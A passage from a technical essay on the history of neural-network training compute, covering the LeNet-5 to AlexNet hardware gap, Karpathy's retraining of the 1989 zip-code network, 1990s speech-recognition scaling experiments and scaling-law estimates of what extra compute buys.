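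Warp is the fairest comparison because a well-funded laboratory could buy one. Two months of training on a Warp in 1988 would have provided more compute than any neural network on Epoch AI's list used before 2000.

### Why AlexNet's GPUs were 85,000 times faster

AlexNet's two GPUs averaged 990 billion FLOP/s, about 85,000 times the average speed of LeNet-5's processor. Peak hardware speed rose by a factor of 7,900, from 400 million to 3.16 trillion FLOP/s, and utilisation rose by a factor of 11, from 3% to 31%.

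Part of the increase in peak speed came from using 32-bit numbers. GPUs of that generation were eight times faster with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, while a processor like the R10000 was equally fast with both.

| Change from LeNet-5's run to AlexNet's | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two chips instead of one | 2 |
| Faster chip, both working with 64-bit numbers | 495 |
| GPU's extra speed with 32-bit numbers | 8 |
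| Higher utilisation | 11 |
| Total | 85,000 |

Under Moore's law, speed would grow by a factor of about 130 over 14 years if it doubled every two years, and about 650 if it doubled every 18 months. The 495-fold gain per chip falls between them. The remaining factor of about 170 came from using two chips, using less precise numbers and keeping the arithmetic units busier. The single-chip gain matches Moore's law partly by luck, since a GPU and a general-purpose processor are different designs, but the total gain is far more than Moore's law alone would have produced.

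Both papers give training times as ranges, so the total is between 63,000 and 113,000. It could be twice as large, because the wording of the 1998 paper allows that LeNet-5's two to three days of training covered only ten passes through the data instead of twenty.

The factor of 11 may partly reflect better programming rather than faster hardware. LeNet-5 ran in SN3.1, a general tool that its developers had built on their own dialect of Lisp, while Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote highly optimised GPU code for convolution. Carefully tuned programs had already reached 72% of peak speed on Warp and 54% on GF11. If LeNet-5's program had been tuned to reach 30%, the network would have trained in about six hours on the same processor. Memory speed would have limited such tuning in 1998, but careful programming could probably have achieved some of the gain.

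### The language models of 2007

KN-LM and SB-LM, the two word-count models that Epoch AI places above AlexNet, come from Google's work on machine translation. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes that work. Google used 400 machines for KN-LM and 1,500 for SB-LM.

The FLOP figures look like estimates based on machine time. Building KN-LM from 31 billion words took the 400 machines two days, so its figure of 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP implies 11 billion FLOP/s per machine. At that rate, 1,500 machines would reach SB-LM's 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in one day. Counting every sequence of up to five words in 31 billion words takes only about 1.6 × 10¹¹ additions, millions of times fewer than the listed total. Better software later removed much of the need for a cluster, and about seven years later KenLM, a toolkit for such models, built one with 500 billion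 distinct sequences on a single machine.

So the two models are good evidence of how much computing a large company could spare, but not that anyone had done more training arithmetic than AlexNet took. In 2007 Google gave a translation project 1,500 machines that, at peak speed, could have done AlexNet's arithmetic three times in a day. At the 17% utilisation that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, they would have taken about two days to train AlexNet, if someone could have spread the training across them without much loss. Google's first neural network of that size on the list dates from July 2012.

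### Whether compute lay unused after 2010

Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that frontier training compute grew so fast between 2010 and 2018 because of a "compute overhang". Experiments used little of the compute available, so once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could increase training compute quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

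If it is right, growth should have come mainly from adding chips at first and from better chips and longer runs later. The number of chips in some of the largest runs fits this. AlexNet used two GPUs in 2012, and the image network VGG16 used four in 2014. In 2016 Google used 800 GPUs for a neural architecture search. Compute rose by a factor of 4,700 between AlexNet and that search, and the extra chips account for a factor of 400. Compute rose by a factor of 17,000 from the search to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but extra chips account for a factor of only 20.

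The choice of the 2016 system matters, though. The search trained 12,800 separate networks, which are much easier to divide among 800 GPUs than one large network. The pattern is the same but weaker with GPT-3 as the dividing point instead. Extra chips then account for a factor of 5,000 out of 660,000 between 2012 and 2020, and for 20 out of 1,600 between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

Computers already had far more capacity than neural networks used in the 1990s. In two months, ASCI Red could have done 16,000 times as much arithmetic as it took to train the largest neural network of that decade, yet training compute grew much more slowly then than it did after 2010. This suggests that spare capacity allows fast growth but isn't enough to start it.

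By 2010, a single laboratory could afford some of that capacity. Krizhevsky and colleagues had none to spare, since GPU memory and the number of days they were willing to wait limited the size of their network. Companies such as Google had spare capacity, with thousands of machines and, before AlexNet, little reason to use them to train a network that recognised photographs.

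## Retraining the 1989 digit network today

Spare capacity on the old machines would have mattered only if the old networks could have used it. One way to find out is to retrain an old network on a modern computer, which is close to the test McCarthy proposed. The best-documented case is the zip-code network that LeCun, Boser and colleagues introduced in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022, partly for fun and partly as a case study of how deep learning progresses. He first trained it much as its makers had, then added newer techniques one at a time, and finally gave it more data. He kept the network the same size throughout.

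### Rebuilding the network

The network's input is a 16 × 16 greyscale image of a digit. Its first layer has 12 feature maps of 8 × 8 units and its second has 12 of 4 × 4, followed by a layer of 30 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit. Nearly 60% of the 9,760 weights feed into the 30-unit layer.

Karpathy had to guess several details. He believed the original digits were lost, so he drew 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images at random from MNIST and shrank them from 28 × 28 pixels to 16 × 16. The 1989 paper does not explain which sheets in the first layer feed which sheets in the second, so he connected them in overlapping blocks. The formula for the range of the starting weights seemed to have lost a square root sign in the PDF, so he restored it. He was also unsure exactly which S-shaped function the original network used. He trained with plain gradient descent instead of the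 original second-order method.

His laptop finished the 23 passes in 90 seconds instead of three days, about 3,000 times faster. The rebuilt network misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits (4.09%), while the original misread 102 (5.00% in the paper). On the training images it misread 0.62%, worse than the original's 0.14%. The difference on the test digits could be chance, because with so few test images an error rate of 4% or 5% has a standard error of almost half a percentage point.

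*LeCun 1989 CNN*, an online demonstration written without a machine-learning library, reached an error rate of 4.19% after 23 training passes in about 27 seconds. It also used MNIST digits, so it confirms Karpathy's reconstruction but gives little evidence of how either would perform on the original data. Students can repeat the experiment with Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of exercises on a shared research computing platform.

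### From 4.09% to 1.59%

In 1989, the target for the correct digit's output was +1 and the target for the other nine was −1, and training reduced the squared differences. Karpathy replaced this with cross-entropy, now the standard loss for classification. It turns the ten outputs z₀ to z₉ into probabilities and makes the loss

−log p, where p = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and c is the correct digit. The network then got every training image right, but its test error was 4.38%, no better than before.

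Next he switched to AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and shrinks the weights slightly at every update. This lowered the test error to 3.59%. He then shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel in each direction and raised the number of passes from 23 to 60, which lowered the error to 2.19%.

Karpathy's last step was to apply dropout to a quarter of the inputs to the 30 hidden units and switch to AlexNet's simpler activation function. After 80 training passes, the error fell to 1.59%, or 32 misclassified digits. Karpathy credited most of this improvement to dropout, because changing the activation function in the original network had brought no substantial gain.

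| Version | Training images | Passes | Compute (1989 run = 1) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 1 | 5.00% |
| Rebuilt, 2022 | 7,291 | 23 | 1 | 4.09% |
| With cross-entropy | 7,291 | 23 | 1 | 4.38% |
| With AdamW as well | 7,291 | 23 | 1 | 3.59% |
| With shifted images as well | 7,291 | 60 | 2.6 | 2.19% |
| With dropout and the new activation as well | 7,291 | 80 | 3.5 | 1.59% |
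| Old methods, more images | 50,000 | 100 | 30 | 2.74% |
| All the new techniques, more images | 50,000 | not given | not given | 1.25% |

The compute column counts how many times the network processed an image, assuming the same arithmetic each time.

### Why extra passes did not help

Karpathy tried using more compute by making more passes through the same images, with nothing else changed, and found that this did not substantially improve the results. He mentions this only in a parenthesis and gives no figures, but his other results make it easy to believe. After 23 passes, the rebuilt network misread only 45 of its 7,291 training images, so further passes had little left to correct. With cross-entropy, it misread no training images but still misread more than 4% of new digits. LeNet-5's test error similarly levelled off halfway through training.

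Shifting the images and using dropout are forms of regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. With shifted images, the training error rose from zero to 1.70% while the test error fell. Extra passes became useful again because the images varied from pass to pass.

The final network misread 50 fewer test digits than the rebuilt one. The new loss and optimiser, which needed no extra passes, accounted for ten of the 50, and regularisation and longer training together accounted for the other forty. Extra compute without the new techniques gained almost nothing, but Karpathy doesn't report how the full recipe did after only 23 passes, so we can't tell how much of the gain would have come without the extra compute.

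### What the better recipe would have cost in 1989

Karpathy estimated that training would take almost four times as long, which would have turned three days on the 1989 workstation into nearly twelve. The extra passes alone give a factor of 3.5, or about ten and a half days. AdamW adds some work because it does roughly a dozen operations per weight at every update. If the weights were updated after every image, the run would take about two weeks.

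The final run used about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, not counting AdamW's extra work. This is only about 30% more than LeCun's group used to train LeNet-1, also from 1989, so the group already had enough compute for this recipe but lacked the techniques. Dropout became known around 2012, and Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies, appeared in the mid-2010s.

Faster machines could still have helped researchers find such techniques sooner. Training the five versions, from the rebuilt network to the one with 1.59% error, would have taken almost four weeks on the 1989 workstation, even if every idea had worked the first time. At the speed of Karpathy's laptop, it takes about 15 minutes. He also tried several things that did not help, each of which would have taken at least another few days in 1989. The usual compute figures don't include these trials.

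With 50,000 training images and the old methods, the error fell to 2.74%, but the 100 passes would have taken the workstation about three months, and someone would have had to label the extra 43,000 digits. The new techniques did better with the original 7,291 images and about a ninth of the compute. Combining them with the larger dataset lowered the error to 1.25%. That was seven fewer mistakes than with the smaller dataset, too small a difference to mean much on this test set.

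Karpathy also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a much newer type of image network, with about as many weights and as much arithmetic as the 1989 network, but it could not match the older network. He pointed out that many later inventions, such as residual connections, matter mainly in much larger networks, so someone who tried them in 1989 might have concluded that they didn't work.

He expected a larger network to bring further gains and thought that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. He did not test this, because a larger network takes longer to read each digit. His results show that extra passes did little for a network of this size, but they do not show what a larger one could have achieved.

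### The substitute digits

The original digits may have survived. Stanford hosts a set of postal digits from AT&T's neural network group with exactly 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. According to Florida State University, these images have been deslanted, or straightened, so they may differ from those the network was trained and tested on in 1989. Straightening can greatly reduce errors. A plain network with 300 hidden units misread 4.7% of ordinary MNIST digits, but a similar one misread only 1.6% of straightened ones.

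The postal digits were also harder than MNIST. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues wrote in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995) that a program had cut the digits out of images of whole zip codes, sometimes cutting off part of a digit or including stray ink. About 2% of the test images were so badly damaged that they were often unrecognisable. The group removed the worst examples from the training set but not from the test set, which may be why the 1995 paper gives 7,064 training digits instead of 7,291.

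Two per cent of the test set is about 40 digits. If the original network misread all of them, and the new recipe removed 60% of its other 62 mistakes, the same share as on MNIST, the total would fall from 102 to about 65, for an error of 3.2% instead of 1.59%. This calculation is rough, but Stanford calls 2.5% an excellent result on this test set. The techniques would probably still have helped on the real zip codes, though by less than the MNIST figures suggest.

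Karpathy's figures also come from one run of each version, and he mentions no separate set of images for choosing between techniques. If he chose them by test error, the final error rate is slightly too low. These problems matter little for the overall drop from 4.09% to 1.59%, but they could account for some of the smaller improvements along the way.

### The makers' own rerun

The AT&T group had already retrained one of its old networks on more data. In their 1995 comparison of digit-reading methods, LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-1, which the group had originally designed for the postal digits, on the 60,000 MNIST images and tested it against larger successors. The training times below are for a Sparc 10 workstation.

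| Network | Multiply-adds per image | Training time (days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100,000 | 3 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 260,000 | 14 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies | 340,000 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Three LeNet-4s, with distorted copies | about 455,000 on average | 35 | 0.7% |

LeNet-4 made a third fewer mistakes than LeNet-1, even though LeNet-1 had six times as many images as in its original training. Here more compute did improve the results, because the group used it to train a larger network that could make use of the extra data. Part of the gain may come from sharper images, since LeNet-1 received digits shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels and the larger networks received them at 20 × 20.

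The system in the last row used a method called boosting. The group trained one network normally, then trained a second on a mixture of images, half of which the first had misread. The third learned from images on which the first two disagreed. Because LeNet-4 made so few mistakes, 60,000 images did not contain enough hard cases, so the group generated more by distorting the originals. The combined system took two and a half times as long to train as a single LeNet-4 and cut the error from 1.1% to 0.7%. By 1995 the group was already using extra computer time to make up for missing data, much as Karpathy did with his shifted images.

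In 1995, LeCun and colleagues thought that training LeNet-5 five years earlier would have taken several months, but in 1998 they gave a figure of several weeks. They also recalled being "starved for training data" on the postal digits. In 2010, plain networks trained on GPUs set an MNIST record, a later example of old methods made larger.

### Old language models with more compute

Digit recognition is a poor test of how much more compute can help, because the error rate was already low and labelled examples were scarce. Text provides far more examples. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, retrained the design that Bengio and his co-workers used in 2003 and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words, so lower is better.

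| Model | Weights (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design, original size | 32 | 216.0 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 | 128.2 |
| Modernised, 1 layer | 123 | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 | 25.0 |

The Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is the modern benchmark. Making the old model seven times larger accounts for about a quarter of the improvement from 216 to 31.7, measured on a logarithmic scale, which matches the loss that training minimises. The modernised one-layer model did much better than the enlarged old model, though it had only a little over half as many weights.

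Adding layers without newer techniques would have made the model worse. The 16-layer version relied on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that error signals can pass through many layers. Perplexity rose to 660 when Sun and Iyyer removed these connections, and to 418.5 when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Both results are worse than the small 2003 model's, so a researcher in 2003 with a far faster computer could have trained a deep network of this kind and concluded that depth was a mistake.

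According to Sun and Iyyer, the 2003 model had a window of only five words because of hardware limits. In their modernised version, widening the window from three words to fifty cut perplexity from 87 to about 40. The modernised model still performed worse than the Transformer overall, mostly because it made poor use of distant words, but it did better with fewer than twenty words of context.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute LSTMs, the older design, and Transformers need to reach the same loss on web text. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million weights for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. At a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80), it needed 29 times as much.

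In these experiments, extra compute could make up for an older design, but the multiple needed kept growing. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four refinements made to the Transformer since 2017, the compute needed rose by a roughly constant factor, which suggests that the widening gap comes from the basic architecture. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, though this relies on extending their trend lines.

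Gundlach and colleagues updated the 1997 LSTM to follow the practice of the years just before the Transformer. They used a single layer, which beat two layers at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested. They found very little published work on how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Reaching the easier of the two targets took their LSTM roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 250 times the compute of the 1997 original.

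## Speech experiments that made networks larger, from 1999 to 2014

Speech recognition researchers tested the effect of size while the old network design was still in use. In 1998 a group in Berkeley gradually enlarged its networks and training sets until one training run took three weeks. In 2014 a group at Stanford used GPUs to train similar networks on about 15 times as much speech. Together, the experiments give an idea of how much the old design could improve with size, and how much of the later progress came from other changes.

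### How a network fits into a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Its usual score is the word error rate (WER),

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words in the correct transcript, S is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, D is the number it left out and I is the number it added. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

Most speech recognisers of the 1990s used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each standing for a sound or part of one. The recogniser searched for a word sequence that fitted the audio and was likely under a language model. This required a score for how well each short slice of audio, called a frame, matched each state. Conventional systems used mixtures of bell curves to calculate this score as P(x|q), the probability of the audio x given the state q.

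In a hybrid system, a neural network supplies the scores. Bourlard and Morgan, in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, described an early version. The network works the other way round and estimates P(q|x), the probability of each state given the audio. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(x|q) / P(x) = P(q|x) / P(q).

P(x) is the same for every state, so it does not affect which word sequence the system chooses. The system therefore divides each network output by P(q), which is how common the state is. Researchers can enlarge the network without changing the rest of the recogniser, so this arrangement suits experiments on size.

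### The Broadcast News grid

The Berkeley group worked at the International Computer Science Institute with partners in Cambridge and Sheffield. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, recall that they and others had worried that such simple networks could not make use of large amounts of speech. Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, had already used simulated data and real speech to study how the number of weights affects performance on new examples.

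Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, tested the effects of network size and amount of training speech on recordings of North American news programmes. Their networks had a single hidden layer, took a window of nine frames as input, and had 54 outputs, one for each phonetic category. They trained a network for every combination of four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units) and four amounts of speech (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). At one frame every 16 milliseconds, 74 hours gives about 16 million training examples, which they called patterns.

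Larger networks and more speech both reduced errors. In slides from that September, Ellis (1998) reported a word error rate of 40% for a network with about 200,000 weights trained on 4 million patterns, and 33% for one with 800,000 weights trained on 16 million. The larger network took 11 days to train on special-purpose hardware. Making the network and the data four times larger multiplied the arithmetic per pass by 16 and removed about a sixth of the errors, or roughly 9% each time both doubled. Ellis and Morgan found that the returns diminished for the largest systems.

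They also looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of training time between network size and data, and settled on about 25 patterns per weight. Three networks in the grid show how the rule works. All take the same arithmetic per pass:

- 500 hidden units and 37 hours of speech, about 97 patterns per weight
- 1,000 hidden units and 18.5 hours, about 24
- 2,000 hidden units and 9.25 hours, about 6

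By the rule, the middle one should do best. A researcher with four times as much computing time should then double both the network and the data, which keeps their ratio constant. This fits the rule LeCun's group used to match a network's capacity to its number of examples.

The ratio of 25 training patterns per weight does not apply to other tasks. LeNet-5 had one training image per weight. Neighbouring speech patterns also share eight of their nine frames, so 25 of them contain much less information than 25 separate examples.

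### The 21-day run

Because of these results, the group decided to double the network again and use all 142 hours of available speech. Ellis reported in *Broadcast News* (1998) that error fell over a series of three networks. Their input described each frame of sound with 28 numbers instead of 13, so they had nearly twice as many weights per hidden unit as the networks in the grid.

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Weights (millions) | Patterns per weight | Training time (days) | WER alone | WER combined with recurrent networks |
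|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 0.6 | 14 | 4 | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 1.2 | 14 | 7 | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 2.4 | 13 | 21 | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The first doubling removed 8.5% of the errors and the second 10.5%, but some of the second gain may have come from better training labels, which the group improved between the last two runs. It had labelled each frame with a sound automatically, and it used each new recogniser to redo the labels. One earlier round of relabelling had removed 2% of the errors of the 2,000-unit network. If the two later rounds each did as much, the larger network and extra speech removed only about 7%.

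Robinson and colleagues put the largest run at about 10¹⁵ parameter updates, counting one update per weight per pattern. With 2.4 million weights and 32 million patterns, this is about 13 passes through the data. At six FLOP per update, the run took about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The number of updates is a round figure, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Even so, the speech network used about 190 times as much compute as the 1997 LSTM, the largest 1990s run on Epoch AI's list. Including the speech network reduces the gap in training compute between AlexNet and the largest known 1990s network from 4.2 orders of magnitude to 1.9. Two months on ASCI Red would then have provided about 90 times the compute of the decade's largest known run, instead of 16,000 times.

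Despite all this compute, the hybrid system was not competitive. Ellis's *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (1998) lists the results of that year's official evaluation. The system that included the 8,000-unit network had error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two test sets, about 1.6 times those of the best entries (13.8% and 12.4%), which came from groups using conventional methods.

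The recurrent networks in the same system had about 80,000 weights each, one-thirtieth as many as the 8,000-unit network, yet Robinson and colleagues report that the recurrent part of the system had a lower error rate on their development test, 27.2% compared with 29.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large network, because the group had removed the upper half of its frequency range to make its mistakes different from those of the recurrent networks. Combining the large network with the recurrent ones reduced the error to 25.4%. In the group's experience, each model added to such a combination removed about 8% of the errors, up to four models. Doubling both the network and the data had a similar effect but took four times the arithmetic.

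The recurrent networks might also have improved with size, but they ran on a different machine whose memory limited them to 256 feedback units.

### Depth with the same number of weights

Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, varied the network's size, number of hidden layers and training method while keeping the rest of the recogniser fixed. They trained on about 2,100 hours of telephone conversations. Their networks classified speech into 8,725 states instead of 54 phonetic categories, with different states for the same sound depending on the sounds around it. The hidden units used the same simple activation function as AlexNet.

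The table gives word error rates on their main test set. A conventional recogniser trained on the same speech had an error rate of 26.9%.

| Weights | 1 hidden layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 25.8% | 21.4% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| 100 million | 24.6% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 200 million | 24.3% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 400 million | not trained | not trained | 19.1% | not trained |

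Every unit in these networks connects to every unit of the next layer, so networks with the same number of weights need the same amount of arithmetic per pattern. At 36 million weights, using five hidden layers instead of one removed 20% of the errors without adding arithmetic. Making the five-layer network eleven times larger removed only 7% of the errors.

When discussing these results, Maas and colleagues write that depth matters much more than size, but in their closing section they call total size the most critical factor. Both statements fit the table if the first refers to going from one layer to several and the second to networks that already have several layers. Maas and colleagues recommend three to five layers.

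Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013), in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, had found the same pattern with 309 hours of telephone speech. A network with five layers of 2,048 units had an error rate of 17.2%, while a network of the older design, with a single layer and the same number of weights, had 22.5%. Widening the single layer to about 16,000 units lowered the error rate only to 22.1%, slightly better than the 23.6% of the conventional system they compared with.

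Their explanation is that each layer makes the network less sensitive to irrelevant differences in the sound. Most weights in a wide network are small, and the S-shaped function flattens at both ends, so a small change in the input usually shrinks as it passes through the layers. Consistent with this explanation, adjusting the audio for the length of each speaker's vocal tract removed 7% of the errors of a network with one hidden layer but only 2% of the errors of one with seven, presumably because the deep network had already learned to ignore much of the variation between speakers.

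Training methods also affected error rates. Momentum controls how far each weight update continues in the direction of earlier ones. Maas and colleagues raised it from 0.90, the value most earlier work had used, to 0.99, and the error of a five-layer network with 36 million weights fell from 22.8% to 20.6%. This reduced error more than making the network eleven times larger, and it added no arithmetic to a training pass. Researchers first thought that deep networks needed pre-training, which starts the weights from values learned without labels, but later work found nearly identical results from random starting weights.

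Larger networks needed more training speech to be useful. With only 300 hours, going from 36 million to 200 million weights cut the error on the training speech from 17.5% to 11.6% but cut the test error only from 21.2% to 20.9%. Dropout lowered the test error by a few tenths of a point. With 2,100 hours, the same increase in size lowered the test error by 1.3 points.

Maas and colleagues argue that modern systems are "quite similar to long-standing neural network acoustic modeling approaches", but with more computing power, larger training sets and better optimisation. They also say that limits on computing and data severely slowed earlier research on neural networks for speech. Their own results clearly support the claims about data and optimisation. Adding weights also helped, but going from one hidden layer to several helped more, and that doesn't require a faster computer if the network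 stays the same size.

### Extending the 1999 curve

The smallest single-layer network in the 2014 study is a good approximation of a larger Berkeley network. It had 15 times as many weights as the 8,000-unit network and was trained on 15 times as many hours of speech, or nearly four doublings of both. If each doubling had kept removing 9% of the errors, the Berkeley network's error rate would have fallen by 31%, from 31.6% to about 22%. The hybrid system would then have made about 1.1 times as many errors as the best conventional systems did in 1998.

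The 2014 results are close to this. The single-layer network made 4% fewer errors than the conventional recogniser on the main test set and 9% more on a second one. So the old design, made 15 times larger and trained with newer methods, performed about as well as the conventional approach. A five-layer network with the same number of weights made fewer errors than the conventional recogniser on both test sets, including 23% fewer on the main one.

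Depth removed 20% of the errors in the 2014 study. On the 1999 curve, doing the same by size alone would take a little over two doublings of both network and data, or about 25 times the compute. Matching the 24% reduction that Yu and colleagues achieved would take nearly 50 times. Halving the error of the 8,000-unit network would take seven doublings, to a million hidden units and 18,000 hours of speech, and about 10²⁰ FLOP, 200 times what AlexNet used. These figures assume that returns did not diminish, although Ellis and Morgan had seen signs that they did.

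The Stanford group had much more compute. If their frames were the usual 10 milliseconds apart, one pass through the 2,100 hours took about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the smallest networks, about 27 times as much as the whole 21-day run. One pass for a network with 400 million weights took 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly four times as much as AlexNet's entire training.

But the two studies are only loosely comparable. One used news programmes and the other telephone conversations, and their recognisers had different language models and sound categories. The 1998 conventional systems were the best entries in a competition, while Maas and colleagues built theirs mostly from a standard recipe. Maas and colleagues also did not train a single-layer network with the old methods, so it is unclear how much of their 2014 single-layer result came from its 8,725 states, its activation function and its momentum setting.

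Neither study shows whether depth would have helped in 1998. A network with five layers of about 745 units would have had as many weights as the 8,000-unit network, and the Berkeley hardware could have done the arithmetic. Yu and colleagues found that deep networks beat shallow ones of equal size when each layer was wide enough, but their layers had 2,048 units. Depth might have helped less with narrower layers, and researchers in 1998 would also have needed to find training settings that worked for five layers.

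Later work on news broadcasts is closer to the Berkeley task. *Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (2013) includes an ordinary network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 400 hours of broadcast news. Like the Berkeley networks, it took nine frames as input. It had about four times as many weights as the 8,000-unit network and was trained on nearly three times as much speech. The 1999 curve would predict an error rate of about 25% at that size, but the network's error rates were 15.1% and 13.4% on two test sets from 2004. Some of the difference must come from depth, but the system also adapted its input to each speaker, trained on whole sequences in a final stage, and used different recordings.

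Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues reported in *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) that the error rates on those two test sets had fallen to 6.5% and 5.9%. Their system combined LSTMs with networks that used residual connections and added a neural language model, so it was not simply a larger version of the 1999 design.

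## Statistical estimates of what extra compute buys

In the Berkeley speech experiments, each doubling of both the network and the training speech removed about 9% of the errors. Researchers have since found similar patterns, which they call scaling laws, in images and text. They can use a scaling law to estimate what a much larger training run would achieve without doing it. The available estimates suggest that 100,000 times more compute would reduce a network's errors by a factor of two to four. Researchers disagree about whether any amount of compute could have replaced the better methods that came later.

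### How a scaling law works

The simplest scaling law is

error = k × C^(−b),

where C is training compute, k is a constant and b is the exponent. Multiplying the compute by a factor m divides the error by m^b. With an exponent of 0.11, for example, 100,000 times as much compute divides the error by 10^(5 × 0.11), or about 3.5. A network that misread half of its test images would then misread 14% of them. Halving the error takes about 550 times as much compute.

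The law holds only if the network and the data grow together. A more detailed formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022 and Gundlach and colleagues reuse, shows why:

L = E + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Training compute is about 6ND.

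If a developer increases N and D in the right proportion, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the excess loss L − E falls as C^(−0.15). If the data stay fixed, the third term never shrinks, so when the two terms start out equal, even an infinitely large network can only halve the excess loss. Extra passes through the same images add neither weights nor new data, which fits Karpathy's finding that they did little for the zip-code network.

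### The exponent for image recognition

The exponent of 0.11 comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020). They plotted published ImageNet error rates against the arithmetic each network needs for one pass, on logarithmic scales. A straight line fitted to 51 networks had a slope of −0.11. They express this as compute growing with the ninth power of performance, where performance is one divided by the error. The 95% interval for that power is 7 to 13.9. Differences in compute explained 43% of the variation in the results.

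Theory allows a better exponent, 0.25. Thompson and colleagues assume that a network needs at least as many weights as training examples. Compute is proportional to weights times examples, so it grows at least as the square of the number of examples. In statistical theory, error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the examples and sixteen times the compute.

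| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Error divided by, for 100,000 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical best case | 0.25 | 18 | 16 times |
| ImageNet networks, arithmetic per pass | 0.11 | 3.5 | 550 times |
| ImageNet networks, machine time | 0.07 | 2.2 | 20,000 times |
| Berkeley speech networks, 1998 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 20,000 times |

The third row uses machine-time estimates for 13 networks, not corrected for utilisation. These estimates are rougher than arithmetic per pass but closer to total training compute. The last row follows from the Berkeley results, in which 16 times the arithmetic cut the word error rate from 40% to 33%.

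Applying the exponent of 0.11 to the whole compute gap between LeNet-5 and AlexNet therefore probably overstates the reduction in error. The gap is a little over five orders of magnitude, but only 3.3 of them come from arithmetic per image. Applying the exponent to those 3.3 alone divides the error by 2.3.

The fit also doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, because newer networks were usually both larger and better designed. Thompson and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding the year of publication to the regression. The exponent stayed at 0.11, and the explained variation rose from 43% to 55%. Three years of better methods improved results about as much as ten times the compute.

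Extrapolation is much less reliable than the fit. Thompson and colleagues also tried an exponential law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed number of percentage points from the error, and it fitted almost as well as the power law. But reducing the best ImageNet error of the time, 11.5%, to 5% requires 10⁵ times as much compute under the power law and 10¹³ times as much under the exponential law. Applying any such law to the networks of the 1990s means extrapolating at least as far.

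### The 44-fold fall in the cost of matching AlexNet

A scaling law describes how performance changes with compute when the method stays the same. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead measured how much compute different methods needed to reach the same performance. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the result of an AlexNet they had trained themselves. This is lower than the original AlexNet's result, partly because they showed the network only one central crop of each photograph.

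They then trained later networks on the same 1.28 million images, mostly with public code and standard settings, and noted the epoch in which each first matched AlexNet's accuracy. From that they calculated how many operations each network needed to reach that point.

| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
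| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 1/4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 1/11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 1/25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 1/44 |

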